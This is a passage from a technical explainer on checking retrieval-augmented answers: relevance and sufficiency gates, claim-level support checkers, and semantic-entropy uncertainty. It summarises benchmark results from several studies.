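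A perfect gate would have reached 60.8% on Natural Questions and 73.6% on TriviaQA. The real gate achieved only a small part of that benefit, but on TriviaQA it avoided most of the searches and improved the answers.

### Similarity scores in a medical assistant

A search gives the system a similarity score for every passage. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and the passage's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Dropping passages that score below a cutoff takes almost no extra computation. The system needs some test of this kind because a vector search always returns the closest passages, even if the collection contains nothing useful.

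In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tried to build this gate for a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents for the three closest to the question, and a small language model uses them to write an answer with citations. The assistant is a research prototype, and Ren has no results from clinical use.

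To test the gate, Ren took questions from cases written by nurses in Kenya and had a large language model grade the relevance of the retrieved passages from 0 to 6. This gave 6,228 graded question-passage pairs. Cosine similarity separated passages graded 3 or higher from the rest with an AUROC of 0.72. A rule based on the top passage's lead over the others reached only 0.57.

Ren then set a stricter standard, a grade of at least 5, which means the content is complete and specific. About 20% of the passages met it. For every 1,000 passages, of which 200 are good, the cutoffs give roughly these results.

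| Similarity cutoff | Passages kept | Good passages among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 700 | 180 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 360 | 125 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 110 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With the loose cutoff, the gate keeps 90% of the good passages (its recall), but only about one in four of the passages it keeps is good (its precision). With the strict cutoff, it keeps 24% of the good passages, and most of the passages it keeps are still not good enough.

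Similarity is a poor guide to whether a passage answers a question, because a definition or an exercise can closely match the question's words without answering it. Two of Ren's test questions show this. Both described the same pregnant patient and asked for treatment options, but one used the words "severe nausea" and the other used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". For "severe nausea", the search found a section on managing the condition, and the answer named several drugs. For the medical term, the top three passages included a section that defined the condition and an exercise in which students had to find out the treatment. The answer was only that "an antiemetic will be given", with no drug named.

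Even perfect relevance scores would not show whether the passages will improve the answer. On the Kenyan cases, the assistant's model included 32.8% of the key facts in the experts' answers without passages and 27.9% with them. Ren also tested whether the similarity score could distinguish questions where retrieval helped from those where it hurt. The AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. That test covered 300 questions with a different small model and a plainer prompt, so the figure doesn't describe the assistant. On the same questions, a perfect gate, which would use passages only when they helped, would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%.

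Ren concludes that a usable signal would have to come from the model that writes the answer, through its confidence or the agreement among repeated answers. Ren did not test this inference, and it goes further than the results support. The gates in the experiment used only similarity scores, so their failure does not rule out a check that reads the passages before the model answers.

### A second model judges the passages

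Such a check can test whether the passages provide sufficient context, as Joren and colleagues defined it in 2024. Passages on the right subject can still be insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Passages that contradict each other without settling the matter are also insufficient.

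Joren and colleagues automated the judgement with a second language model, the rater. They prompt it to break the question into steps, answer each step from the passages and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. In one worked example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the passages, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated until 2001, so the verdict is 1.

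With that example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 87% without it. Searching the passages for the known correct answer agreed on 81%, but a live system couldn't do that because it doesn't have the correct answer. With only 115 cases, the true agreement rate behind the 93% could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. The rater also has to read all the passages for every question, which can take as much computation as answering it.

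Joren and colleagues also had language models answer these 115 questions. People had labelled 63 of them as having sufficient context and 52 as lacking it. A perfect sufficiency gate would have blocked those 52.

| Model | Right / wrong, no gate | Right / wrong, perfect gate | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 / 30 | 53 / 9 | 66% → 85% |
| GPT-4o | 64 / 16 | 52 / 8 | 80% → 87% |
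| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 / 21 | 54 / 2 | 74% → 96% |

The gate works very well for Gemini and Claude. It removes 21 of Gemini's 30 wrong answers and 19 of Claude's 21, and blocks only five right answers from each model. GPT-4o already declined most questions it couldn't answer, so the gate removes only eight of its wrong answers, and it also blocks 12 right ones.

Gemini answered nine of the 63 questions wrongly even though the passages were sufficient, and a better gate could not stop those errors. Some errors of this kind occur because the source conflicts with the reference answer. In others, the model fails to combine facts from several passages or gets the arithmetic wrong. Joren and colleagues often could not find the cause.

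A sufficiency gate can also block many correct answers. Joren and colleagues report that, on three larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that lacked sufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from memory. For instance, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married… with Children*. The passages listed the actresses but not their sitcom roles. The rater also made mistakes, so some contexts it called insufficient may have been sufficient.

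The 35–62% range depends heavily on the questions. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, the same three models were right only 10–23% of the time without sufficient context. A company asking about its own leave policy can expect accuracy nearer the low end, because its models will have learned little about that policy in training.

Adding passages also made models decline less often. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is expected, because the passages often contain the answer. But when they didn't, Gemini still gave a wrong answer to 40% of the hand-labelled questions and Claude to 37%. Because of such cases, Joren and colleagues recommend combining the sufficiency verdict with the model's self-rating.

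### Detecting missing evidence quickly

These models date from 2024, and running a large rater on every question takes a lot of compute. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, asked whether a small local program could replace it. Their test compares two sets of passages for the same question. For "When was Parasite's director born?", one set contains a passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his birth year. The other set replaces the birth-year passage with one about an award the film won. A good check scores the complete set higher. They report the share of pairs in which the check does this, counting ties as half, as in AUROC.

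An easy test can make a weak check look excellent. One simple check counts the words that the question and passage share. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, it scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about something else, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the passage itself. A developer who tests a check with random irrelevant passages may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

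The method, called RINSE, adds up three scores with equal weight after correcting each for the number of passages:

- The coverage score cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match to each piece in the passages. It should fall if part of the question has no match.
- The answer-span score comes from a small question-answering model, which compares its best candidate answer in each passage with the option "no answer". It can catch passages that stay on topic but never answer the question.
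- For the cross-passage score, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model reads the question with up to five passages, and a probe reads its activations. This is for answers that depend on several passages together.

RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier local method and 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model given the prompt from Joren and colleagues. The same prompt was nearly useless on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.540. RINSE also led narrowly, 0.813 to 0.800, on passages from two real search methods.

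The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-6 Luna, which could only answer yes or no. It gave both sets the same verdict in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. A yes-or-no judge that tied on 40% of pairs and got every other pair right would score only 0.80. Asking GPT-6 Luna for a graded score might close the gap.

Results on the NeoQA dataset are good evidence that a developer who wants to find missing passages should look at the passages rather than the finished answer. NeoQA contains invented news, so a model can't answer from memory. On a test of whether the passages were sufficient, RINSE scored 0.773 without an answer, while four checks that read a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, so the answer can't add information about it. The answer can still reveal whether the model misused the passages, which this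 test doesn't measure. The four checks also relied on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and might have done better with a stronger one.

Chen, Hua and Xiao also ran RINSE as a gate in front of 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They had told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, yet the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions with insufficient evidence. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger and may do better. On average, the gate lowered the share of questions answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the gate would stop 125 answers that lacked enough evidence and 78 that had it.

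The gate saved 13.3% of the time spent generating answers in a test where half the questions lacked sufficient evidence. RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question. If the 13.3% doesn't account for that time, the gate saves time only when an answer takes more than about 270 milliseconds. Many of the short answers in the test were faster than that, but a chatbot that writes paragraphs would take much longer. The larger benefit may be that a low score can trigger another search. In the GDPR example, a sufficiency check could have revealed that the search had failed.

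### Training the model to decline

A developer who controls the model can train it to decline when the evidence is insufficient, rather than add a gate. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four versions of the context for each question: one with no useful evidence, one with part of the evidence needed, one with just enough, and one with redundant text added. The model should decline the first two and answer the others.

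After training, the model declined to answer for 93.4% of the insufficient contexts and answered for 83.3% of those with just enough evidence. For 80.7% of the questions, it switched from declining to answering at exactly the right version. On separate questions that the context could not answer, it gave an unsupported answer 9.5% of the time. A simpler method that also trained on all four versions did so 10.1% of the time, so most of the benefit probably comes from training the model on both sufficient and insufficient contexts.

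An earlier attempt by Joren and colleagues failed. They replaced the answers in 20% of the training examples with "I don't know", but on one dataset the share of questions the model declined fell from 12% before training to 1–2% after it. Sato and colleagues used insufficient contexts for half of their examples and paired them with sufficient ones for the same question, which may explain the different results. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model, whereas they can keep a separate gate in place.

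### Passages that are almost enough

Passages that contain part of the answer are harder for models than passages that contain none of it. *CLADE* (2026) compared uninformative pages with pages that gave only the broad family the answer belongs to. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the questions with an uninformative page, but only 55.3% with a page that gave the family. Many of the extra answers were wrong. Some of the drop occurred because the model guessed more often on the questions paired with family pages, even when it saw no page. After a correction for this, an uninformative page raised the rate of declining by an average of 28.5 percentage points across three small models, and a page with only the family raised it by 14.7.

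Misleading passages are a bigger problem than missing evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on the same questions with either missing evidence or fluent passages that supported a wrong answer. The models refused far less often with the misleading passages in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and instruction. A sufficiency check does not catch such passages, because they count as sufficient.

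Stricter instructions or gates also prevent some correct answers. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer although they had enough information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 25.9% of the time, the most of any model tested, but it also correctly declined every question whose sources contradicted each other. A large Qwen3 model declined 12.0% of the answerable questions. A gate in front of a cautious model will block some right answers and few wrong ones, as it did with GPT-4o.

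A single verdict also works poorly when a question has several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that the labels used by Joren and colleagues are binary, and studies questions for which a model should answer some parts and decline others. Suppose an employee asks how many days of parental leave new employees get and who has to approve it, and the passages give only the number of days. A strict check withholds that number, while a lenient one lets the model answer, and the model may invent an approver. To catch an invented approver, a check has to compare each part of the finished answer with the passages.

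## Checking whether the sources support each claim

Suppose Alex's chatbot answers the two-part question about parental leave by saying that new employees get 20 days, must apply in writing and need the regional director's approval. The retrieved passages mention the 20 days and the written application, but the model invented the approval requirement.

### Splitting the answer and combining the verdicts

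The system rates how well the sources support an answer in four steps. First, a language model splits the answer into claims and rewords each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "they must apply in writing" becomes "new employees must apply for parental leave in writing". The system then pairs every claim with every passage in the sources. For each pair, a small classifier or another language model classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not settling it. Finally, the system combines these results into a rating of the whole answer.

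Judges often give a probability of support instead of a bare verdict. For the chatbot's reply, the probabilities might look like this:

| Claim | Leave policy | Application form | Pension rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employees get 20 days | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| They must apply in writing | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| The regional director approves the request | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

If a single passage is enough to support a claim, the claim's score is the highest number in its row. The three scores average 0.69, so a system that releases answers with an average above 0.6 would release this one, including the invented approver. Applying the same threshold to the lowest score, 0.16, would block it. In longer answers, one unsupported claim lowers the average less. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.16, the average is 0.87.

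Using the minimum score has the opposite problem, because one mistaken low score is enough to fail a good answer. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 14% of fully supported answers with three claims and 40% of those with ten. For long answers, it may be better to mark or remove the doubtful claim than to withhold the whole answer.

It also helps to distinguish claims that the passages contradict from claims they don't settle, because another search might find support for the second kind. Many checkers merge the two. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), people who reviewed 300 claims could choose "cannot tell from evidence", but the automatic checkers count such claims as unsupported. *LLMpedia* (2026), which examines an encyclopedia written by GPT-5-mini, reports that 68.4% of claims were true according to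 the evidence and 30.5% were unverifiable. A checker with only two verdicts would group the unverifiable claims with the false ones. Even with three verdicts, human reviewers and the automatic judge often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

### Evidence spread over several passages

Taking the highest score works only if one passage can settle the claim. Suppose a model answers "1969" to the earlier question about the director of *Parasite*. One passage gives 1969 as Bong Joon-ho's birth year, but none names the film's director. The best passage looks convincing, but even together, the passages do not justify the answer. Averaging over passages can hide a contradiction. If one passage contradicts a claim with probability 0.90 and four others each do so with probability 0.02, the average is only 0.20.

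Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, try to solve both problems (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, which means writing an answer from retrieved passages). A small classifier reads the question, the claim and one passage at a time, and gives the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A second classifier then looks at the whole set of probabilities. Its inputs include how many claims have support, the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, how much the passages disagree, and how uncertain the search was. It labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The system releases the answer only if the label is "supported" and the score

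s = P(supported) − βu

reaches a cutoff. Here u combines several signs of uncertainty, and β sets how heavily they count.

Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 test examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several linked facts. They kept all the evidence in some examples, and in others they removed a necessary fact or substituted passages that did not answer the question. They also changed some answers so that the evidence contradicted them. They scored each method by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

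| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest score over passages | 0.595 |
| Average score over passages | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without the benchmark's retrieval scores | 0.837 |
| One classifier that reads all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

The last row overstates SURE-RAG's performance because it uses retrieval scores that come from the way the benchmark was built, which a live system would not have. Without those scores, SURE-RAG performs worse than the classifier that reads all the passages together. Removing the features for disagreement, conflict or claim coverage made almost no difference, though coverage matters little when each answer contains only one claim. The results are therefore good evidence for judging the passages as a set, but weaker evidence for SURE-RAG's way of doing it. SURE-RAG's main advantage over the single classifier is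 that a reviewer can see which passages led to the verdict.

The ranking reverses on HaluBench, a set of longer and more natural answers that a checker has to label safe or unsafe. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.739 on the unsafe answers, compared with 0.334 for SURE-RAG. On 291 examples GPT-4o was right and SURE-RAG was wrong, and on 113 the opposite was true. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the change of subject matter, the longer answers, labels that do not match the ones SURE-RAG learned, and the absence of the controlled evidence conditions it was trained on. The step that combines the scores also seems to be part of the problem, since the best of the simpler methods reached 0.486 using the same small classifier to read each passage. SURE-RAG had probably learned patterns specific to the HotpotQA examples, whereas GPT-4o had not been trained on either task. A specialized checker can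 therefore outperform a general model on data like its training set but do much worse than that model on other data.

### Comparing the judges

Current models still add details that their sources don't contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara that measures how often models do this when they summarize a document. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

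The small classifier inside SURE-RAG works like an entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models need little compute but can miss small changes in meaning. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 646 pairs of medical answers. One answer in each pair was correct, and the other usually differed by about a word. For example, a statement about deaths among patients "with" head injuries became one about patients "without" them. Given the correct passage, an off-the-shelf entailment model had a macro F1 of 56.6 out of 100, while GPT-4o reached 91.3.

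Other judges are trained specifically to detect unsupported claims. MiniCheck, for instance, is a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. In 2026 several companies also released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. You can also give a general model the claim and the passages and ask whether the passages support the claim.

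LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims with human labels, allows a direct comparison of checkers. Its main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim therefore scores 50%. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard, with scores between 78.5% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a general one and also scored 79.5%. They sell the system and do not reveal which models it uses, but they compared it with each of those three models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

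| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The four overall scores are close, but the checkers make different mistakes. The general model catches about 12 more of every 100 unsupported claims than the decision models, but it also wrongly rejects about 10 more of every 100 supported ones. GauntletScore's lead over the general model is well within the margin of error, so combining three models may be little more accurate than using the best one alone.

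Even the best of these checkers would raise many false alarms on a system that rarely makes unsupported claims. On the full benchmark, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch about 39 of them but also flag about 172 supported claims, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

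In the benchmark, splitting helped on full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries of these articles, and decision model A caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 summaries that only GauntletScore judged correctly, and eight of them depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time to find a single wrong detail. However, the general model did no splitting and scored almost as well as GauntletScore on a sample of these articles. With so few unsupported summaries, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

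A drawback of GauntletScore is that it accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while decision model A accepted 88%. GauntletScore often rejected a fair paraphrase or did not confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

The share of claims rated as supported can vary so much between checking models that it means little unless the reader knows which model was used. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions from Reddit comments. Of 2,000 claims, the fact-checking model MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported and a general model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged only 8.7%. Both models flagged the most claims in finance, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

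*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) shows a similar pattern for medical claims that models backed with word-for-word quotes. One judge found that the quotes fully supported 76.3% of GPT-5.4's claims and 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's. A second judge gave 64.1% and 29.6%. When partial support also counted, both models scored above 95% with either judge, so most of the claims without full support had some details that the quotes did not cover.

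Some of this disagreement is about how strictly to judge support, and people disagree about that too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people who labelled the same 49 claims agreed on 87.8% of them. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on 82.4% of a sample and with the other on 94.1% of a different sample. It flagged 12 claims that the first person accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Anyone who uses a support rating should therefore write down what counts as support and compare the judge's ratings with a few hundred claims labelled by that standard.

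### Support labels that a model writes about its own text

A model can also learn to rate support while it writes. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to do this. The trained model decides whether to search, writes a separate candidate sentence from each passage it finds, and then labels the sentence as fully, partially or not supported by that passage. It also labels whether the passage is relevant and how useful the answer is.

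Asai and colleagues collected between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type of label from GPT-4 and trained a second model, the critic, to imitate them. The critic then added labels to 150,000 training examples. The final model learned to write both the text and the labels, so it doesn't need the critic after training.

As the model writes an answer, it uses the labels to help choose between candidate sentences. Each candidate's score is its probability as text plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the best labels. Suppose candidate A has a text probability of 0.5 and a 0.4 probability of full support, while B has 0.3 and 0.8, and their other labels are equal. If support has a weight of 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.1, so the model chooses B. If the weight is 0.25, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so it chooses A. A developer can therefore make the system stricter by raising this weight,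 without retraining the model. In the experiments, a higher weight for support made citations more accurate but lowered a measure of fluency.

On one set of questions with long answers, the smaller Self-RAG model had a citation precision of 66.9%, meaning that about two-thirds of its citations fully supported the text. A version of Llama 2 trained on the same answers, but without the passages and labels, reached only 5.0%. ChatGPT, given retrieved passages but no special training, reached 65.1%. The method worked for a small model of that time, but the comparison with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Self-RAG had also learned to write from passages.

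The critic learned from GPT-4's labels, and the final model learned from the critic's, so the final model can repeat the mistakes of both. Asai and colleagues had people check a small sample of 50 outputs, and report that the labels mostly agreed with their judgements. Using a separate judge avoids the risk that a model is lenient towards its own text.

### Errors that remain with ideal passages

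An experiment with the medical assistant for Zanzibar shows what a support rating can find after retrieval has succeeded. Ren gave three models the same 2,989 questions, with up to three guideline passages already graded as complete and specific. Such passages should pass a check for sufficient context, so any errors in the answers had to come from the model or the sources.

Ren counted statements that contradicted the passages and medical claims that the passages did not support as errors. Omissions and refusals did not count. Lynx, a trained detector with 70 billion parameters, first read every answer. GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers to remove false alarms. Each model answered under three prompts, which produced a range of results.

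| Model | Errors confirmed by GPT-5 | Second estimate, including errors Lynx missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 4 billion parameters | 2.6–3.6% | 19–54% |
| Gemma 3n, similar size | 6.3–6.7% | 27–47% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0–3.7% | 48–96% |

The confirmed errors include contradictions as well as harmless additions. With the plainest prompt, Gemma 3n contradicted its passages in 91 answers and Gemma 4 in 51. Choosing the better of these two small models improved accuracy more than any change to the prompt. A prompt that told Gemma 4 to give concrete advice instead of referring the nurse to a doctor reduced flagged refusals from 27 to 7, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

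Lynx was not accurate enough to use alone. Ren reports a precision between 0.36 and 0.57, so roughly half its flags were false alarms, mostly on answers that refused or left out details. Ren's breakdown of the flags suggests a higher precision for most combinations of model and prompt, between 0.47 and 0.93, so the figure is uncertain. Ren had chosen another model to grade answer quality because it agreed well with doctors, but it was also unsuitable for this task because it too treated refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

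The second estimate is meant to include the errors that Lynx missed. For each pair of model and prompt, GPT-5 read 50 answers that Lynx had passed, and Ren applied the error rate in those 50 to the rest of the passed answers. With one prompt, Qwen3.5 had the lowest rate of confirmed errors in the experiment, 0.97%, and the highest second estimate, 96%. Ren explains that Qwen3.5 wrote the longest answers, which often included sound medical advice that was absent from the three passages. Ren concludes that the second estimate measures length rather than faithfulness, and relies on the first.

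That conclusion is right if the aim is to find dangerous errors. But sound advice that the passages don't mention still counts as unsupported, and perhaps most of Qwen3.5's long answers contained some. The low figures count only what Lynx flagged and GPT-5 confirmed, so they are better read as a minimum. The two estimates differ so much because checking a long answer for any unsupported claim is a very different test from checking it for a harmful error.

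A model can have the right passages and still reach a wrong conclusion. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions with up to four linked steps, giving them every passage they needed. The models answered between 54% and 74% correctly. GPT-4o's score rose from 56% to 78% when it was told to reason step by step, so a large part of the difficulty was combining the facts. The paper uses the term "composition failure" for a wrong answer given despite the right evidence, such as when the model picks the wrong compound from the passages. A support check can catch this, but only if the claim being checked includes what the question asked. Otherwise, a passage may fully support "This compound is toxic" even though the question was about a different compound.

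### When the evidence is the problem

A support rating can't detect an error that the answer shares with its source, as with the hot-dog-eating champion. Even a carefully chosen collection can contain conflicts. Ren traced 16 of the flagged answers to guidelines that contradicted themselves.

Evidence can also be accurate but fail to answer the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits answers into claims, checks them against trusted sources and then the wider web, and returns an apology if it can't find enough support. One question contained the false assumption that the footballer Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. The system found reports of his 2022 victory, which was his first, and treated them as confirming the "second" win. The reports supported the claim that Messi had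 won a World Cup, but not the number in the question. Haque and colleagues suggest checking the question for false assumptions before searching. Another remedy is to make "this was Messi's second World Cup" a separate claim, which the judge then has to compare with the source.

Strict matching causes the opposite error. On questions about global statistics, the same system found support for only 66.9% of its claims, compared with 78.8–86.4% on most other factual questions. Haque and colleagues attribute this to small differences in units or dates between the source and the answer, which affect the percentage more when an answer contains only two or three claims. But some of these differences may be real errors, since a population figure from 2015 doesn't support a claim about 2020.

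The medical answers with small word changes show how much a judge depends on its evidence. Kwok and colleagues ran the same test with the correct passage, with no passage and with a deliberately wrong one. The table gives macro F1 out of 100, where random guessing scores about 50 and giving every answer the same verdict scores 33.3.

| Judge | Correct passage | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
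| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 57.4 | 35.0 |

Both models did worse with a wrong passage than with none. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the passage and are misled by it. Qwen3-4B, at least, may instead have rejected every claim that an irrelevant passage failed to support, since its score of 35.0 is close to the score for giving every answer the same verdict. That would be reasonable given that the test offered only "correct" and "fabricated" as verdicts. A judge that could also answer "not settled" might have avoided many of these errors.

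Some changes were harder to detect than others, even with evidence. A representative checker caught 82.4% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 76.5% of changed numbers, but only 58.8% of reversed negations. A wrong number often doesn't appear in the source passage, whereas a sentence that says "without" instead of "with" still shares nearly all its words with the source. Developers should therefore include reversed negations in any test of a judge for medical or legal answers.

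As a simple remedy, Kwok and colleagues tested withholding the judge's verdict when the passage was a poor match for the question. They measured the match by comparing the words in the two texts, giving more weight to rare words. In a test where half the passages were correct and half were wrong, the judge's macro F1 was 61.0 when it rated every answer and 74.2 when it rated only the half with the best-matching passages. In that half, 99% of the passages were correct. A person would have to review the other half.

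The wrong passages were easy for the gate to reject because they had almost nothing in common with the questions, with an average similarity of 0.03 compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. Similarity is a much weaker guide when the wrong passages come from a real search, as the Kenyan cases showed. The proportion of wrong passages was also artificial, since an ordinary word-based search on the same medical questions found the correct passage at least 93% of the time. The result is a good reason to check the evidence before trusting a support rating, but word matching alone probably won't give developers a 13-point gain.

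## Comparing several answers to the same question

A support rating is useful only if the passages cover the claim. Answer uncertainty doesn't need passages, because it comes from the model that wrote the answer. It can still provide a signal when the search fails, as it did for the GDPR question, and the model answers from memory.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

The simplest measure is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities, though some companies that sell access to a model don't reveal them.

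A model splits the probability of an answer among the different ways of wording it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. "It's Paris" has a probability of only 40%, although the model gives Paris 90% in total.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. The formula is

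H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each answer. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly over more answers. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
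| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The uncertainty in the first row is about the fact and in the second row mostly about how to phrase it, but entropy over wordings is the same for both.

The same problem affects single tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that high entropy at the point where a model commits to an answer can come from different answers or from different spellings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "paris". Across nine Qwen and Llama models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers occurred when the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. In those cases, sampling more answers has a good chance of producing the correct one.

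### Grouping answers by meaning

A developer can have a model answer the same question several times and count how many answers agree. This is easy for numbers or multiple-choice questions, where a program can look for exact matches. For answers written as sentences, the program first has to work out which ones mean the same thing. A related technique, self-consistency, returns the most common answer to the user.

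Semantic entropy compares answers in three steps. First, the model writes, say, ten answers to the same question. A second model sorts them into groups by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match. Finally, a program computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the ten answers.

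Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, and seven answers say 20 days, two say 25 and one says 15. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be 2.30 nats.

The semantic entropy of 0.80 describes the whole set of answers, so it is the same whether the system shows the employee "20 days" or "15 days". Like a score based on the question alone, it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The share of answers that agree with the displayed one can separate them, since it is 0.7 for "20 days" and 0.1 for "15 days". A system that relies on semantic entropy should therefore at least show an answer from the largest group.

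Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and tested it on OPT, a family of early open models. With the largest model they tested, which has 30 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied text. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia. Trivia questions the model got wrong had an average of 3.9 groups, compared with 1.9 for those it got right.

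Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made the method widely known in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them, so the result applies to answers from memory.

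Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training.

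### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten answers give 25 days and the policy allows 20, they form one group with probability 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Ten refusals also score 0. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that word-level entropy has a similar problem, because a model trained to answer "I don't know" does so with as much certainty as it states a fact.

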